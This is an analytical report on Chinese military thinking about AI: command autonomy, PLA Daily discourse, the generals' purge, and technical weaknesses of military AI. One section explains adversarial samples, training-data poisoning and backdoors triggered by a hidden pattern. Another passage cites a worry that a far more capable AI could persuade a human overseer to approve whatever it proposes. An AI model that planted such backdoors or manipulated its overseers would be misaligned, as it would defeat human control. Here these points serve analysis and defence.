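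Zhu still sees a role for physical weapons. The same article calls for breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, and argues that fairly small investments could bring large strategic advantages. In the second article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommend that people and machines cooperate more closely in making decisions, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. Together, the two articles are better evidence of interest in faster command than of a plan to win wars mainly through influence.

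### What the PLA has displayed, bought and tested

China showed some of its new equipment at a military parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025. The government announced beforehand that the parade would include unmanned intelligent systems, underwater forces, electronic and cyber units, and hypersonic weapons. Official news outlets advertised its "high degree of intelligentization". According to Wang and colleagues, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, used this to mean unmanned combat systems, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for registering and monitoring the equipment. The last two concerned preparations and inventory. The machines on display are evidence that China can build unmanned weapons, but they don't show how much those weapons can do without an operator.

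Changes in organization fit the kill web theory more closely. In April 2024, the PLA created an Information Support Force to build and run its networks. In June 2025, it turned a college of the National University of Defense Technology into a university for the new force, with courses on big data, the radio spectrum and data links. The PLA therefore probably considers data transmission a lasting problem. Wang and colleagues also mention footage of a GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter, the kind of mixed force that Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong expected to remain useful.

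Procurement records show that the PLA was spending money on AI as well as writing about it. In 2025, researchers at CSET studied 2,857 award notices for AI-related defense contracts from January 2023 to December 2024, according to CSET's *In The News* page. That is an average of almost four a day. The number of notices is a poor measure of military strength, however, because a contract may pay for a study, a prototype or office software, and the supplier may deliver something that does not work.

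CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) describes requests for proposals in which the PLA seeks systems that recognize faces and ways of walking, recover deleted data, and generate and detect deepfakes. CSET interprets some of these systems as meant for guarding military sites and others as tools for psychological warfare. The requests are surprisingly explicit, probably because the PLA wants to attract commercial companies that do not usually work for it. They are the strongest evidence that the PLA's interest in cognitive operations goes beyond writing essays about them, although a request for deepfake software does not show whom the PLA intends to deceive or whether it has obtained the software.

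Syzov reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, a sign of demand for computing power.

There is better evidence that AI is actually used in logistics. Army, navy and air force units in several provinces have reported using it to manage warehouses, and Wang and colleagues found more detailed news coverage of logistics than of weapons. The difference may partly reflect secrecy, since a warehouse is safer to show on television than a targeting system. Tang Xueqin and colleagues at a PLA logistics university want AI to adjust deliveries during a battle and robots to repair equipment at the front, but they acknowledge that the robots' power supply and movement and the reliability of algorithms are still obstacles.

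The evidence is thinner for combat. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discuss faster OODA loops and cooperating machines only as concepts, though they cite a news report from after their survey period that qualifies the finding on cooperating machines. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones. One operator could control more than 200 of them as they flew in formation and divided tasks such as observing several targets at once.

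The test was an advance on a paper or a simulation, but it took place in a research program, not a combat unit. Wang and colleagues do not mention any attempt to jam or shoot down the drones. They still consider swarms a technology under development, and suggest that foreign analysts follow the PLA's exercises and field tests to see which ideas from the journals reach its troops.

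## Who decides: commanders, machines and the Communist Party

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which one person controlled a swarm of 200 drones. That person must have left most of the flying to software, because no operator can approve every turn that so many drones make. Most Chinese military writers accept such delegation but disagree about how far it should go. The Communist Party also has to decide how far it trusts the officers who would supervise the machines, and since 2023 it has removed many of its most senior officers.

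### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's place in the machine's decision cycle. A human "in the loop" must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself and can stop it. A human "out of the loop" has no part once the action has begun. If software at a coastal missile battery detects an enemy ship, it might wait for an officer's approval, announce that it will fire in 20 seconds unless the officer cancels, or fire and report afterward.

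One weapon can combine all three arrangements. The battery might search the sea with nobody in the loop, choose a missile under supervision and need approval to launch. It therefore means little to say that a weapon has a human in the loop without saying which decision the human makes.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found human-machine teaming in 34 of their 52 articles (65 percent), making it one of the most common themes. Most of the writers want people to remain dominant. They usually say people should make strategic decisions, such as when to start fighting, which plan to follow and when to stop. They give machines more freedom in tactical decisions, such as how to approach a target.

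Chinese military writers differ on which decisions people should keep. Li Xu wrote in 2019 that commanders at all levels must personally make decisions and issue combat orders, and that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". In the same year, Dong Wei and Gao Kai proposed that people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, and that the weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei left people less to do during a battle, since people would exert influence by setting the goals and supplying the software and data. All of these writers could say that people remain in command, although the last proposal would leave people out of the loop for most of the fighting.

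Pollpeter and Kerrigan also describe an article in favor of human control at every step of the OODA loop. Their footnote cites an essay on Chinese emigrants, clearly by mistake, so readers cannot check the survey's strictest position against its source.

The proposed division of labor resembles the one the PLA already uses among people. In *Command Confrontation*, the defense analyst Kania (2025) describes unified, centralized command at the strategic level, which the PLA balances with the "subjective initiative" of commanders who have to act in complex, uncertain battles. Machines would receive some of the latitude that junior commanders have now.

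Dividing decisions by level is hard to maintain when a small action has large consequences. A drone's decision to fire on a foreign patrol ship is tactical, but it may start a war.

### From adviser to commander

Takagi read 2023 PLA Daily articles, some of which forecast that AI will take over command in three stages. In the first, AI improves human decisions. A commander planning a river crossing could ask a language model trained on military history about similar crossings. In the second, the commander gives general guidance, and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan and eventually the whole operational plan. In the third, AI works through the entire process from planning to combat and dominates decision-making.

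A human can stay in the loop during the first two stages, because someone still has to approve the plan. In the third stage, approval would become a formality or disappear.

The forecast relies partly on exam results. AI had outscored 90 percent of American bar exam takers and 99 percent of entrants in a biology competition, so it might also surpass most commanders. But exam questions have set answers, and examiners don't try to conceal information as an enemy does. The same literature cites AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself, as a sign that AI could learn to fight without studying human wars. Jia and Wang's objection to the AlphaGo comparison, that war lacks fixed rules, applies here too.

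The second stage looks much closer than it did in 2023, because general-purpose models have become far better at long planning tasks. Chinese developers have also built tools for it. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", a system from a laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The system combines language models with a virtual assistant to help plan tasks inside command information systems. The article does not show that any headquarters relies on it.

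The third stage exists only in simulation. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that researchers gave an AI program "supreme command authority" in large computer wargames at a university in Shijiazhuang. In their 2024 paper, the researchers cite the rule that the Party commands the gun and explain that too few human commanders were available for the simulations. The program stood in for officers in an exercise, so the headline overstates the research.

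Pollpeter and Kerrigan call the belief that machines will eventually replace commanders a minority view. Li Minghai, for example, expected people and machines to swap roles, with people supporting the machines' decisions. Dong Jianmin thought that humans would stay in the chain of command but that the battlefield would change faster than their brains could process. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen wrote that weapons with "higher-level AI" would be solely responsible for coordinating operations and controlling the pace of battle.

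The two camps overlap more than the word "minority" suggests. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite six articles for the transition to full autonomy, and elsewhere they cite all but Chen and Cong's for the argument that machines cannot replace people. The writers cited on both sides probably meant that people are indispensable now but may not be later, or that machines will take over some decisions but not others. Quoting one sentence from such an article can make its author sound firmly committed to either position.

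### Responsibility and the speed of battle

Apart from the principle that people are the decisive factor in war, the usual Chinese argument for human command concerns responsibility. A 2025 PLA Daily article argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The political scientist Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, cites the article as typical of the newspaper. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College writes that because a model cannot take responsibility, its users must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable.

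The argument shows that a person must answer for what a machine does, but not that a person must make each decision. A ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep, because the captain trained the crew and gave the standing orders. An author can therefore accept the argument and still support weapons that choose their own targets.

Responsibility means less, however, if the commander had no realistic chance to prevent the mistake. Suppose a system proposes a target every 5 seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to check one. The officer can check only two of the 12 targets proposed each minute, so the other ten wait or go unchecked.

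If the officer is in the loop, the unchecked targets wait. After 10 minutes, 100 targets are in the queue, and the officer will not reach the newest for another 50 minutes. A warship moving at 30 knots would travel about 46 kilometers in that time. If the officer is on the loop, the unchecked attacks go ahead unless the officer stops them. The officer is formally responsible for all 12 attacks a minute but has considered only two of them.

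Six officers could keep up if the targets arrived evenly and none needed a second look. But some Chinese authors expect AI to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds or less, and no number of officers could check decisions made at that speed. Having a person consider each attack would mean giving up some of the gain in speed.

The conflict is less serious for some weapons than for others. In the destroyer example, a 30-second check adds little to the cruise missile's 40-minute flight. But when a ship is defending itself, an incoming missile that appears 20 kilometers away and flies at 900 meters per second arrives in 22 seconds, before the officer can finish one check. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate close defense, but a poor reason to remove people from long-range attacks.

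Commanders can also make the important decisions beforehand. For example, they could allow a swarm to attack only radars, inside a marked area, for one hour, with no more than 10 missiles. According to Lim, PLA Daily's discussion of the three kinds of loop describes a similar arrangement, in which commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. Commanders can reasonably be held responsible under this approach because they chose the limits, but they also have to guess what will be in the area an hour later.

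In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University's joint operations college asked whether commanders could hand the authority to fire to artificial general intelligence. They saw a dilemma, because intelligent weapons will frighten an enemy much less if commanders keep that authority, but machines with no connection to human beings will decide who lives and dies if commanders give it up. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

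Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control but doubt that this will always be possible. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. Keeping a person in the loop would not solve that problem, since a much more capable system might persuade the person to approve whatever it proposed.

### How often PLA Daily affirms human command

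Lim, who teaches at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, has measured how often PLA Daily repeats its position on human command. He collected more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026, and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

He searched the full text of the articles for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a person rather than a machine. Phrases such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop" qualified. Neither human readers nor an automated classifier categorized the articles.

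Lim reports that the number of affirming articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper also published far more about AI over the same period, so the share of AI articles that were affirming matters as well as the number.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
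| Affirming articles as a share of AI articles | 4.7 percent | 6.1 percent | 1.3 times |

If the share of AI articles that affirm human command had stayed at its 2018 level, PLA Daily would have published about 117 such articles in 2025. Two-thirds of the increase of 108 articles therefore comes from the growth in writing about AI, and one-third from a greater tendency to affirm human command.

Even that tendency may be smaller than it looks. An article about AI in a warehouse would not normally mention who orders an attack, so the better comparison is with articles that discuss both AI and command, which Lim says roughly tripled. Measured against those, the share of articles affirming human command rose by only about an eighth, and perhaps less, because the tripling is approximate. The figures show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the message about human command, but they are weak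 evidence that the newspaper has become more insistent on it.

Keyword searches also miss context. An article that explains American policy on keeping a "human-in-the-loop" could count as an affirmation, and the search could miss an article that affirms the principle in unusual words. Lim warns that the numbers measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways and do not replace a close reading of the articles.

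The institution must approve what the newspaper prints, so Lim takes the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment", without claiming that officers sincerely believe it. This is a fair reading of most of the articles, but he goes too far in writing that PLA Daily has "consistently" reserved final authority for commanders. The newspaper published the 2023 forecast that AI would dominate decisions, as well as several of the 2019 articles that expected machines to replace people. A search for affirmations of human command leaves out articles with the opposite view.

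The newspaper rarely defends human command by appealing to the Party. In Lim's collection, arguments about the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim adds that professional language can still serve a political purpose, since an officer who writes that algorithms cannot replace commanders may also be defending the officer corps against interference from politicians.

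### The removal of the generals

Xi began a campaign against corruption in the armed forces in mid-2023. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) calls it the country's biggest military purge in half a century. On January 24, 2026, the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience.

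Their fall left the commission with two members: Xi, its chairman and a civilian politician, and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. Five of the six officers Xi had appointed in 2022 were gone. Lim cites an estimate that by the summer of 2026 barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent occupants and nearly half had interim ones. In August, Channel NewsAsia's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that new full generals had taken over key commands, although many other senior officers still appeared to be acting or unconfirmed.

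The Party announced on September 21 that it had expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from its ranks and the military. The charges included breaches of political discipline, corruption and factionalism, according to Prokerala's *Xi's purge of senior army officers poses fresh challenge to China's military* (2026). PLA Daily justified the expulsions in an editorial as removing a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). Key posts were still vacant two days after the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

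Lim argues that these removals reflect Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that the PLA is investing in AI in the hope that machines can make up for their loss. If he is right, the PLA is losing experienced commanders while its newspaper tells readers that nothing can replace them.

Other analysts have suggested similar motives. Sam Bresnick and two coauthors, who examined thousands of procurement requests, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command. They thought the leaders might want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Before Zhang Youxia's fall, Nouwens (2025) wrote in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persisted at high rank, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty.

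The idea fits an older concern about delegation. Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, argued that the Party had given the military too much authority and too little oversight, and that these problems had motivated repeated reforms. AI could appear to help with both problems. Software could report every order to Beijing and follow rules written there, so leaders could allow quick decisions at the front without giving officers more power.

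Lim's counts of PLA Daily articles cannot establish that Xi thinks this way, because they record only what the newspaper printed. Lim says the reasons for removing Zhang Youxia and Liu remain uncertain, and mentions suggestions that the two had clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization.

The order of events also counts against a simple version of the thesis. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, about six years before the purge began, so the purge could have strengthened his interest in AI but did not create it. The PLA also had reasons to want AI that were unrelated to disloyal generals, including competition with the United States and more data than its staffs could handle.

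PLA Daily's message is ambiguous evidence too. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing commanders, someone is imposing the change on a military that has publicly rejected it. But the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so he could have had its editors drop the message if he wanted machines to replace commanders. The newspaper still prints it, which may mean that he agrees with it. Evidence that command software was going mainly to headquarters with vacant posts, or that spending on it had jumped after the removals, would support the thesis better than the counts do.

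Lim's argument about honesty does not depend on Xi's motives. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may hide bad news. Suppose a brigade has 60 working vehicles and its commander reports 90. Planning software that receives the report might give the brigade a task that needs 80. The plan would fail, as would a human planner's based on the same report, but it might look more reliable because a computer produced it.

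The problem affects software that uses reports on readiness, supplies or personnel. A program that finds ships in radar data is much less exposed, because its data does not come from officers who may be too frightened to report honestly. The decision-support tools that might compensate for weak commanders therefore depend most on those commanders' honesty.

PLA Daily discusses data quality and false reporting but does not connect them to the purge. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to data quality or similar subjects, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. No article argued that political pressure might corrupt the reports on which military AI depends. The leadership does know about the false reports, since disciplinary rules issued by the Central Military Commission at the end of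 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

Lim offers two explanations for the silence. Authors may see the connection but be unable to publish it, or they may not have noticed it. Censorship is more likely, because publishing it would mean blaming the chairman's campaign in the newspaper of the commission he chairs. Either way, officers cannot use the newspaper to discuss a remedy.

### The "five incapables"

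The PLA criticized its own officers long before these removals. Its phrase "five incapables" refers to some officers' inability to judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with unexpected events.

AI could help commanders by combining reports into a picture of the battle, summarizing orders from above, comparing options and planning troop movements. It would probably help least with unexpected events, because a model is least reliable in situations unlike those in its training data.

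Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that none of their 52 articles proposed AI as a remedy for such deficiencies. Several proposed using AI to help the PLA catch up with American technology, a less embarrassing weakness to admit. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research organization, disagrees, saying that PLA writings "often" treat AI as a shortcut around a lack of combat experience. But it gives no count, and lack of experience is a different problem from incompetence. Its example, an article about using ChatGPT for data analysis and decision support, does not mention a shortage of experience.

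Wang and colleagues, writing more than four years after Pollpeter and Kerrigan, say that the PLA might use advanced AI to compensate for officers' shortcomings, and that foreign analysts should watch for this. This is a prediction, not a report that the PLA has adopted such a program. There is therefore little direct evidence that the PLA intends AI to make up for the five incapables, though the procurement requests make the idea plausible.

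AI could also hide the problem by speeding up the PLA's staff work without improving its command. An officer who cannot judge a situation may be unable to tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones, and will then follow them all or ignore them all.

Chinese researchers have responded with proposals for training. Wang and colleagues found calls for a standard set of AI courses, a library of example cases of people and machines working together, and rewards for officers who learn the skills. One group suggested temporarily sending military personnel to large national construction projects that use AI, so that they could practice with the technology. Officers could learn there when to question software, but they wouldn't face an enemy trying to mislead the software.

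Other researchers want the software to present options differently depending on the officer's background, the stage of the decision and the degree of uncertainty. An experienced planner might see five possible routes and the assumptions behind them, for example, while a new officer might see two routes and a short explanation. This would make decisions easier but give the designers some of the commander's power, because an officer cannot choose a route that the system does not show.

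### Political control of the machines

In larger PLA units, a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and a Party committee decides important questions. The committee cannot meet every time a drone finds a target, so it would have to exercise control by approving the rules beforehand, as a commander would.

For the Party, a politically reliable AI system might be one that avoids forbidden statements, obeys only authorized orders or gives accurate advice. These aims can conflict. If a general asks a model how likely a landing on Taiwan is to fail, an accurate answer may be politically unwelcome, and a model that has learned to avoid unwelcome answers could give the general false confidence. A report described by The Washington Times (2023) raised this danger after China required chatbots to support "socialist core values". It also assessed that Chinese military officials feared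 AI could help efforts to undermine the Party, or that enemies could break into PLA systems and use them against it.

The Party would still face the problem of loyalty if software replaced people. A program cannot accept a bribe or join a faction of generals, but an engineer could change its instructions, so the Party would need to trust the people who write, train and update it. Commanders might find the engineers' work harder to inspect than an officer's conduct.

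Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI. This surprised them because civilian authorities had introduced several rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume any system it uses already meets political requirements. The absence does not show that the PLA has ignored the problem, because the sample leans toward engineering journals and such work is likely to be secret.

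## Why military AI may fail: poor data, opaque models and enemy deception

Chinese specialists doubt that AI would work as intended in a war, because the PLA has little data from real fighting, engineers often cannot explain a model's answers, and an enemy will try to make those answers wrong. The most detailed record of these doubts is in the 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that Bresnick read most closely.

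Some of the doubts are out of date. Jia and Wang, like some other authors in that period, thought AI was suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries, which is no longer true. The complaints about data, deception and testing are less dated because they depend more on the nature of war and the PLA's habits than on the models' capabilities.

### Doubts about trustworthiness

Bresnick groups the complaints about trust under six headings. The table illustrates each one with an imaginary program that looks for enemy warships.

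| Concern | How the program might fail | What Chinese authors wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | It labels a ferry a destroyer and nobody can find out why | Machine learning is a "black box", which creates hidden dangers |
| Controllability | It keeps sending targets to a missile battery after an officer tells it to stop | People may not be able to control AI completely, so its military use needs restrictions |
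| Reliability | It works one day and fails the next in similar conditions | Autonomous weapons have reliability problems |
| Robustness and security | It fails when the enemy paints a pattern on a deck | Adversarial samples can deceive neural networks |
| Predictability | Its operators cannot tell how it will classify an unfamiliar ship | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes |
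| Bias | It flags small boats too often because most hostile ships in its training data were small | Bias is a particular concern in image recognition |

Eight of the 20 examples Bresnick lists concern explainability, and one concerns bias. The list is a selection, so these numbers do not measure how common each worry is.

A neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, labels a picture through millions of small calculations. An engineer can read every number in the network without finding a reason for the label that a person would understand, so the network may be right for a bad reason. If most of the destroyers in its training pictures were in rough seas, it may have learned to recognize waves and would miss a destroyer in a calm harbor.

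Wang and colleagues found that some scholars in recent Chinese work expect AI to make mistakes that no human would, and expect users to overlook them because they are hard to imagine. An officer testing the program would check whether it had confused a destroyer with a frigate, but would probably not think of the waves.

Opaque advice can lead people to trust a machine too little or too much. Some writers in Bresnick's sample expect people to reject recommendations they cannot understand. Others fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. An explanation would help with both problems only if it were true, but a language model can give a convincing reason unrelated to how it reached its answer.

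The authors propose few ways to make models less opaque. Some expect explainability to become a focus of research, and others want militaries to use opaque models cautiously or restrict their use. Their more practical proposals concern data, networks and testing.

### Too little data from real wars

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the PLA has no recordings of its current aircraft, missiles and drones in one. Several authors therefore doubt that it has enough combat data to train intelligent weapons. Wang and colleagues found the same complaint in articles from 2024 and 2025, especially about air combat and underwater operations, where sensors also perform poorly.

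Exercises produce data, but on a smaller scale and at a lower intensity than combat. The "enemy" is usually another PLA unit, so a model may learn the PLA's habits instead of a foreign navy's. Pilots in an exercise also know that nobody is trying to kill them, so a model trained on their reactions to simulated missiles may be wrong about how pilots react to real ones.

The PLA also wastes some of the data it has. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some records on paper and seldom digitized them, which introduced errors and made the records hard to pass on. Others complained that the PLA tracked its data poorly and that services and weapons systems did not share what they collected. For example, a coastal radar station might have years of handwritten notes on one class of foreign destroyer, while the laboratory that needs them does not know they exist.

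Data from a battle would also be hard to label. Most machine learning needs examples labeled with the right answer. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but after a battle nobody may know whether a radar contact was a destroyer or a decoy. Takagi found the same point in a 2023 PLA Daily article, which noted that intercepted messages and reconnaissance reports arrive without labels and that enemy camouflage mixes false data with true. The article expressed doubt that methods that had worked for speech recognition or self-driving cars would work as well in military operations.

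Wrong labels are especially harmful because they can also corrupt the test. If analysts have recorded 100 decoys as destroyers, a model that makes the same mistake will match the records and get a high score.

AI does better where records are plentiful and people can check them. *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (Sun, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a model made 27,300 predictions of how much ammunition units would need. It was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the existing system. These figures come from the American command responsible for the program, so they may be too favorable. Still, a depot can count the ammunition it issued last quarter, which is much easier than finding out what a radar contact was.

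### An illustration: ten hostile ships among a thousand

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of the 1,000 ships in an area are hostile. A recognition program misses 5 percent of the hostile ships and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Then the fleet moves to unfamiliar waters, with haze and local fishing boats that were not in the training data, and the error rates double to 10 percent and 4 percent.

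| Average result | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile ships flagged | 9.5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Other ships flagged | 19.8 of 990 | 39.6 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are false | 68 percent | 81 percent |

In familiar conditions, about two flags in three are false because innocent ships far outnumber hostile ones, as with the missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles. In unfamiliar conditions, the system finds almost as many hostile ships as before but raises twice as many false alarms. According to Bresnick, some Chinese authors describe similar real-world problems, saying that conditions at sea interfere with sensors and that it is hard to tell military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters.

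How much the false alarms matter depends on how the fleet responds to them. The program helps a great deal if a drone inspects every flagged ship, because it has reduced the search from 1,000 ships to about 29. But if the fleet fires a missile at every flagged ship, it will attack about 20 innocent ships to hit nine or 10 hostile ones.

An exercise could easily hide this problem. With 100 hostile ships and 100 others, the same program would flag 95 of the hostile ships and two of the others, so 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Exercise planners have good reason to include many hostile ships, since crews learn little from an exercise with few of them.

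### Synthetic data and small samples

Chinese engineers hope to make up for missing data in several ways, including by generating synthetic data. For example, a computer could draw a destroyer from 500 angles in 20 kinds of weather to produce 10,000 labeled pictures. Wang and colleagues found recent papers that add such data to small collections of real data. Some also use ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does.

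Synthetic data can cover rare situations, but not a decoy the enemy has kept secret. Some of the writers Bresnick read also complain that simulations are slow and expensive.

Another approach is to learn more from each real example. In transfer learning, engineers first train a model on a related subject with plenty of data, such as a million photographs of merchant ships, and then adjust it using 200 photographs of warships. Bayesian program learning describes an object as a combination of familiar parts, so a model that has learned to recognize masts, guns and radar domes might learn a new class of ship from a few pictures. Engineers also use models with fewer adjustable numbers, which are less able to memorize a small sample.

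Human knowledge can also fill some gaps in the data. Chinese authors suggest combining data with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a class of destroyer and the radar it carries. If a model identified a ship as that class but the ship's radar signal matched a different class, the software could flag the identification as doubtful. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* similarly describes a small language model that uses stored expert knowledge to help pick out names and other key items in text, because good labeled examples are scarce.

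Some authors want commercial companies to process military data, which they expect to cut costs and improve quality. Companies are good at cleaning and labeling data, but they lack recordings of the kind of war the AI would be used in, because China has not fought one. Wang and colleagues think the best data would come from AI systems used in exercises or combat, and they advise foreign analysts to watch for such use.

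Some Chinese experts doubt that any amount of data could give a weapon the equivalent of combat experience. They may be too pessimistic about tasks such as recognizing a known ship, because the physics is the same in peace and war. Their doubt is more convincing when the task is predicting an enemy commander, who can change habits.

### Decoys, poisoned data and backdoors

The simplest way to fool an AI system is an ordinary decoy, which requires no knowledge of the software. Chinese writers say their country's hypersonic missiles are hard for American radars and infrared satellites to detect, but they worry that camouflage and false targets could deceive Chinese sensors. They also complain about the sensors themselves. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that domestic products were much worse than the best foreign ones, though he was also asking for state funding,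 which gave him a reason to emphasize the gap.

One proposed remedy is to use many sensors of different kinds, so that quantity makes up for poor quality. A wooden ship with a radar reflector might fool a radar but not an infrared camera. Sensors of the same kind are much less useful for checking one another, because one decoy can fool them all.

An adversarial sample exploits the way a particular model works. Suppose a program multiplies each of 10,000 pixels in an image of a ship by a small number, adds up the results and labels the ship hostile if the total is above zero. An enemy who knows those numbers can change every pixel slightly to lower the total. No single change is visible, but together they can change the label from "hostile" to "harmless". Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. A ship's crew cannot edit the pixels in an enemy's camera, so they would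 need paint or panels that had the same effect from different angles and in different light.

An enemy can also poison a model by corrupting the data it learns from. Some writers in Bresnick's sample warn that this could make a system unusable, and that larger collections of data are harder to protect. The PLA needs to collect and share more data to deal with scarcity, but every new source and connection gives an enemy another place to insert false data.

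A backdoor is a hidden way to take control of a system or change its behavior. A ship recognizer with a backdoor might work perfectly except when a certain pattern appeared on a ship's funnel, when it would always label the ship "merchant ship". Ordinary tests would reveal this only if one of the test pictures included the pattern. Chinese researchers worry that backdoors in AI systems could become targets for enemy operations. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have responded with a framework for grading the vulnerability of different AI systems, and others have studied how to detect malicious code, according to Wang and colleagues.

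Chinese authors also propose stronger network defenses. Under a "zero-trust" design, every user and device must prove its identity for each request, even from inside the network. Some authors recommend blockchain, which stores copies of linked records on many computers so that a change to one copy is easy to notice. This would protect a stored radar report, but would not show whether the report described a real target or a decoy.

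One article supports its warning about cyberattacks with a 2011 incident at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. Malware got into computers there, but the US Air Force called it a nuisance and said the crews never lost control of their aircraft. The incident shows that malware can reach a military drone base, but it is poor evidence that an enemy can take over the drones. Some Chinese experts point out that a force may not know whether an enemy has entered its networks, so even a suspicion could lead its commanders to distrust a system that was working properly.

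An enemy could also attack the infrastructure that military AI runs on. Kang and Li, professors at the PLA Army Engineering University, worry about strikes on computing centers and power plants. Sun, a major general and researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, unintentionally shows why such strikes might work. He considers large models too bulky for command posts, which have to be small, mobile and dispersed, so he proposes putting the models in large data centers and connecting the command posts to them.

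This would let a small headquarters use a very capable model, but one missile or cut cable could cut off many headquarters at once. Smaller models have improved since the early systems Sun uses as examples, such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A command post could keep a smaller model as a backup and accept weaker advice when the connection failed.

Sun also wants to use such weaknesses against China's opponents, so the PLA's research on deceiving machines serves attack as well as defense. He cites Mao's teaching on contradiction to argue that every spear eventually meets a shield, and calls for "counter-AI" theory, tactics and weapons that would win by "breaking intelligence" (破智).

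### The limits of language models

PLA Daily published its first article on ChatGPT in 2023. According to Zhang's *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, the article identified uses in gathering information and influencing opinion, but also described general weaknesses of AI and suggested that human innovation could provide an advantage over it.

According to Takagi, later articles that year explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training data. They said it therefore needed huge amounts of good data, could not recognize its own errors or take in new information as events happened, and gave answers little better than random on military subjects outside its training. They added that an enemy might contaminate the data.

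Some of these limits have eased. Models have become much better at checking their work, and software can now give them new documents to read before they answer. But secrecy still keeps most military knowledge out of public training data, and an enemy can still plant false documents.

Chinese researchers worry most about hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible answer that is false or that nobody can verify. Sun blames it mainly on the internet, where true and false material are mixed. That is only part of the cause, because a model trained entirely on true statements learns what a likely answer looks like and could still combine those statements into a false one.

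The usual remedy is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a special subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, judged existing language models too prone to hallucination for direct use in military work with public sources. They collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects and used them to fine-tune Llama, a model from the American company Meta. They reported that the resulting model, ChatBIT, beat Vicuna, a general chatbot of similar size, on every measure.

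The measures, called BLEU and ROUGE, count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are a poor test of truth. A chatbot that gave a missile's range as 3,000 kilometers instead of 300 could still score very well if every other word matched. The result shows that ChatBIT learned to write more like its military sources, but is weak evidence that it hallucinates less.

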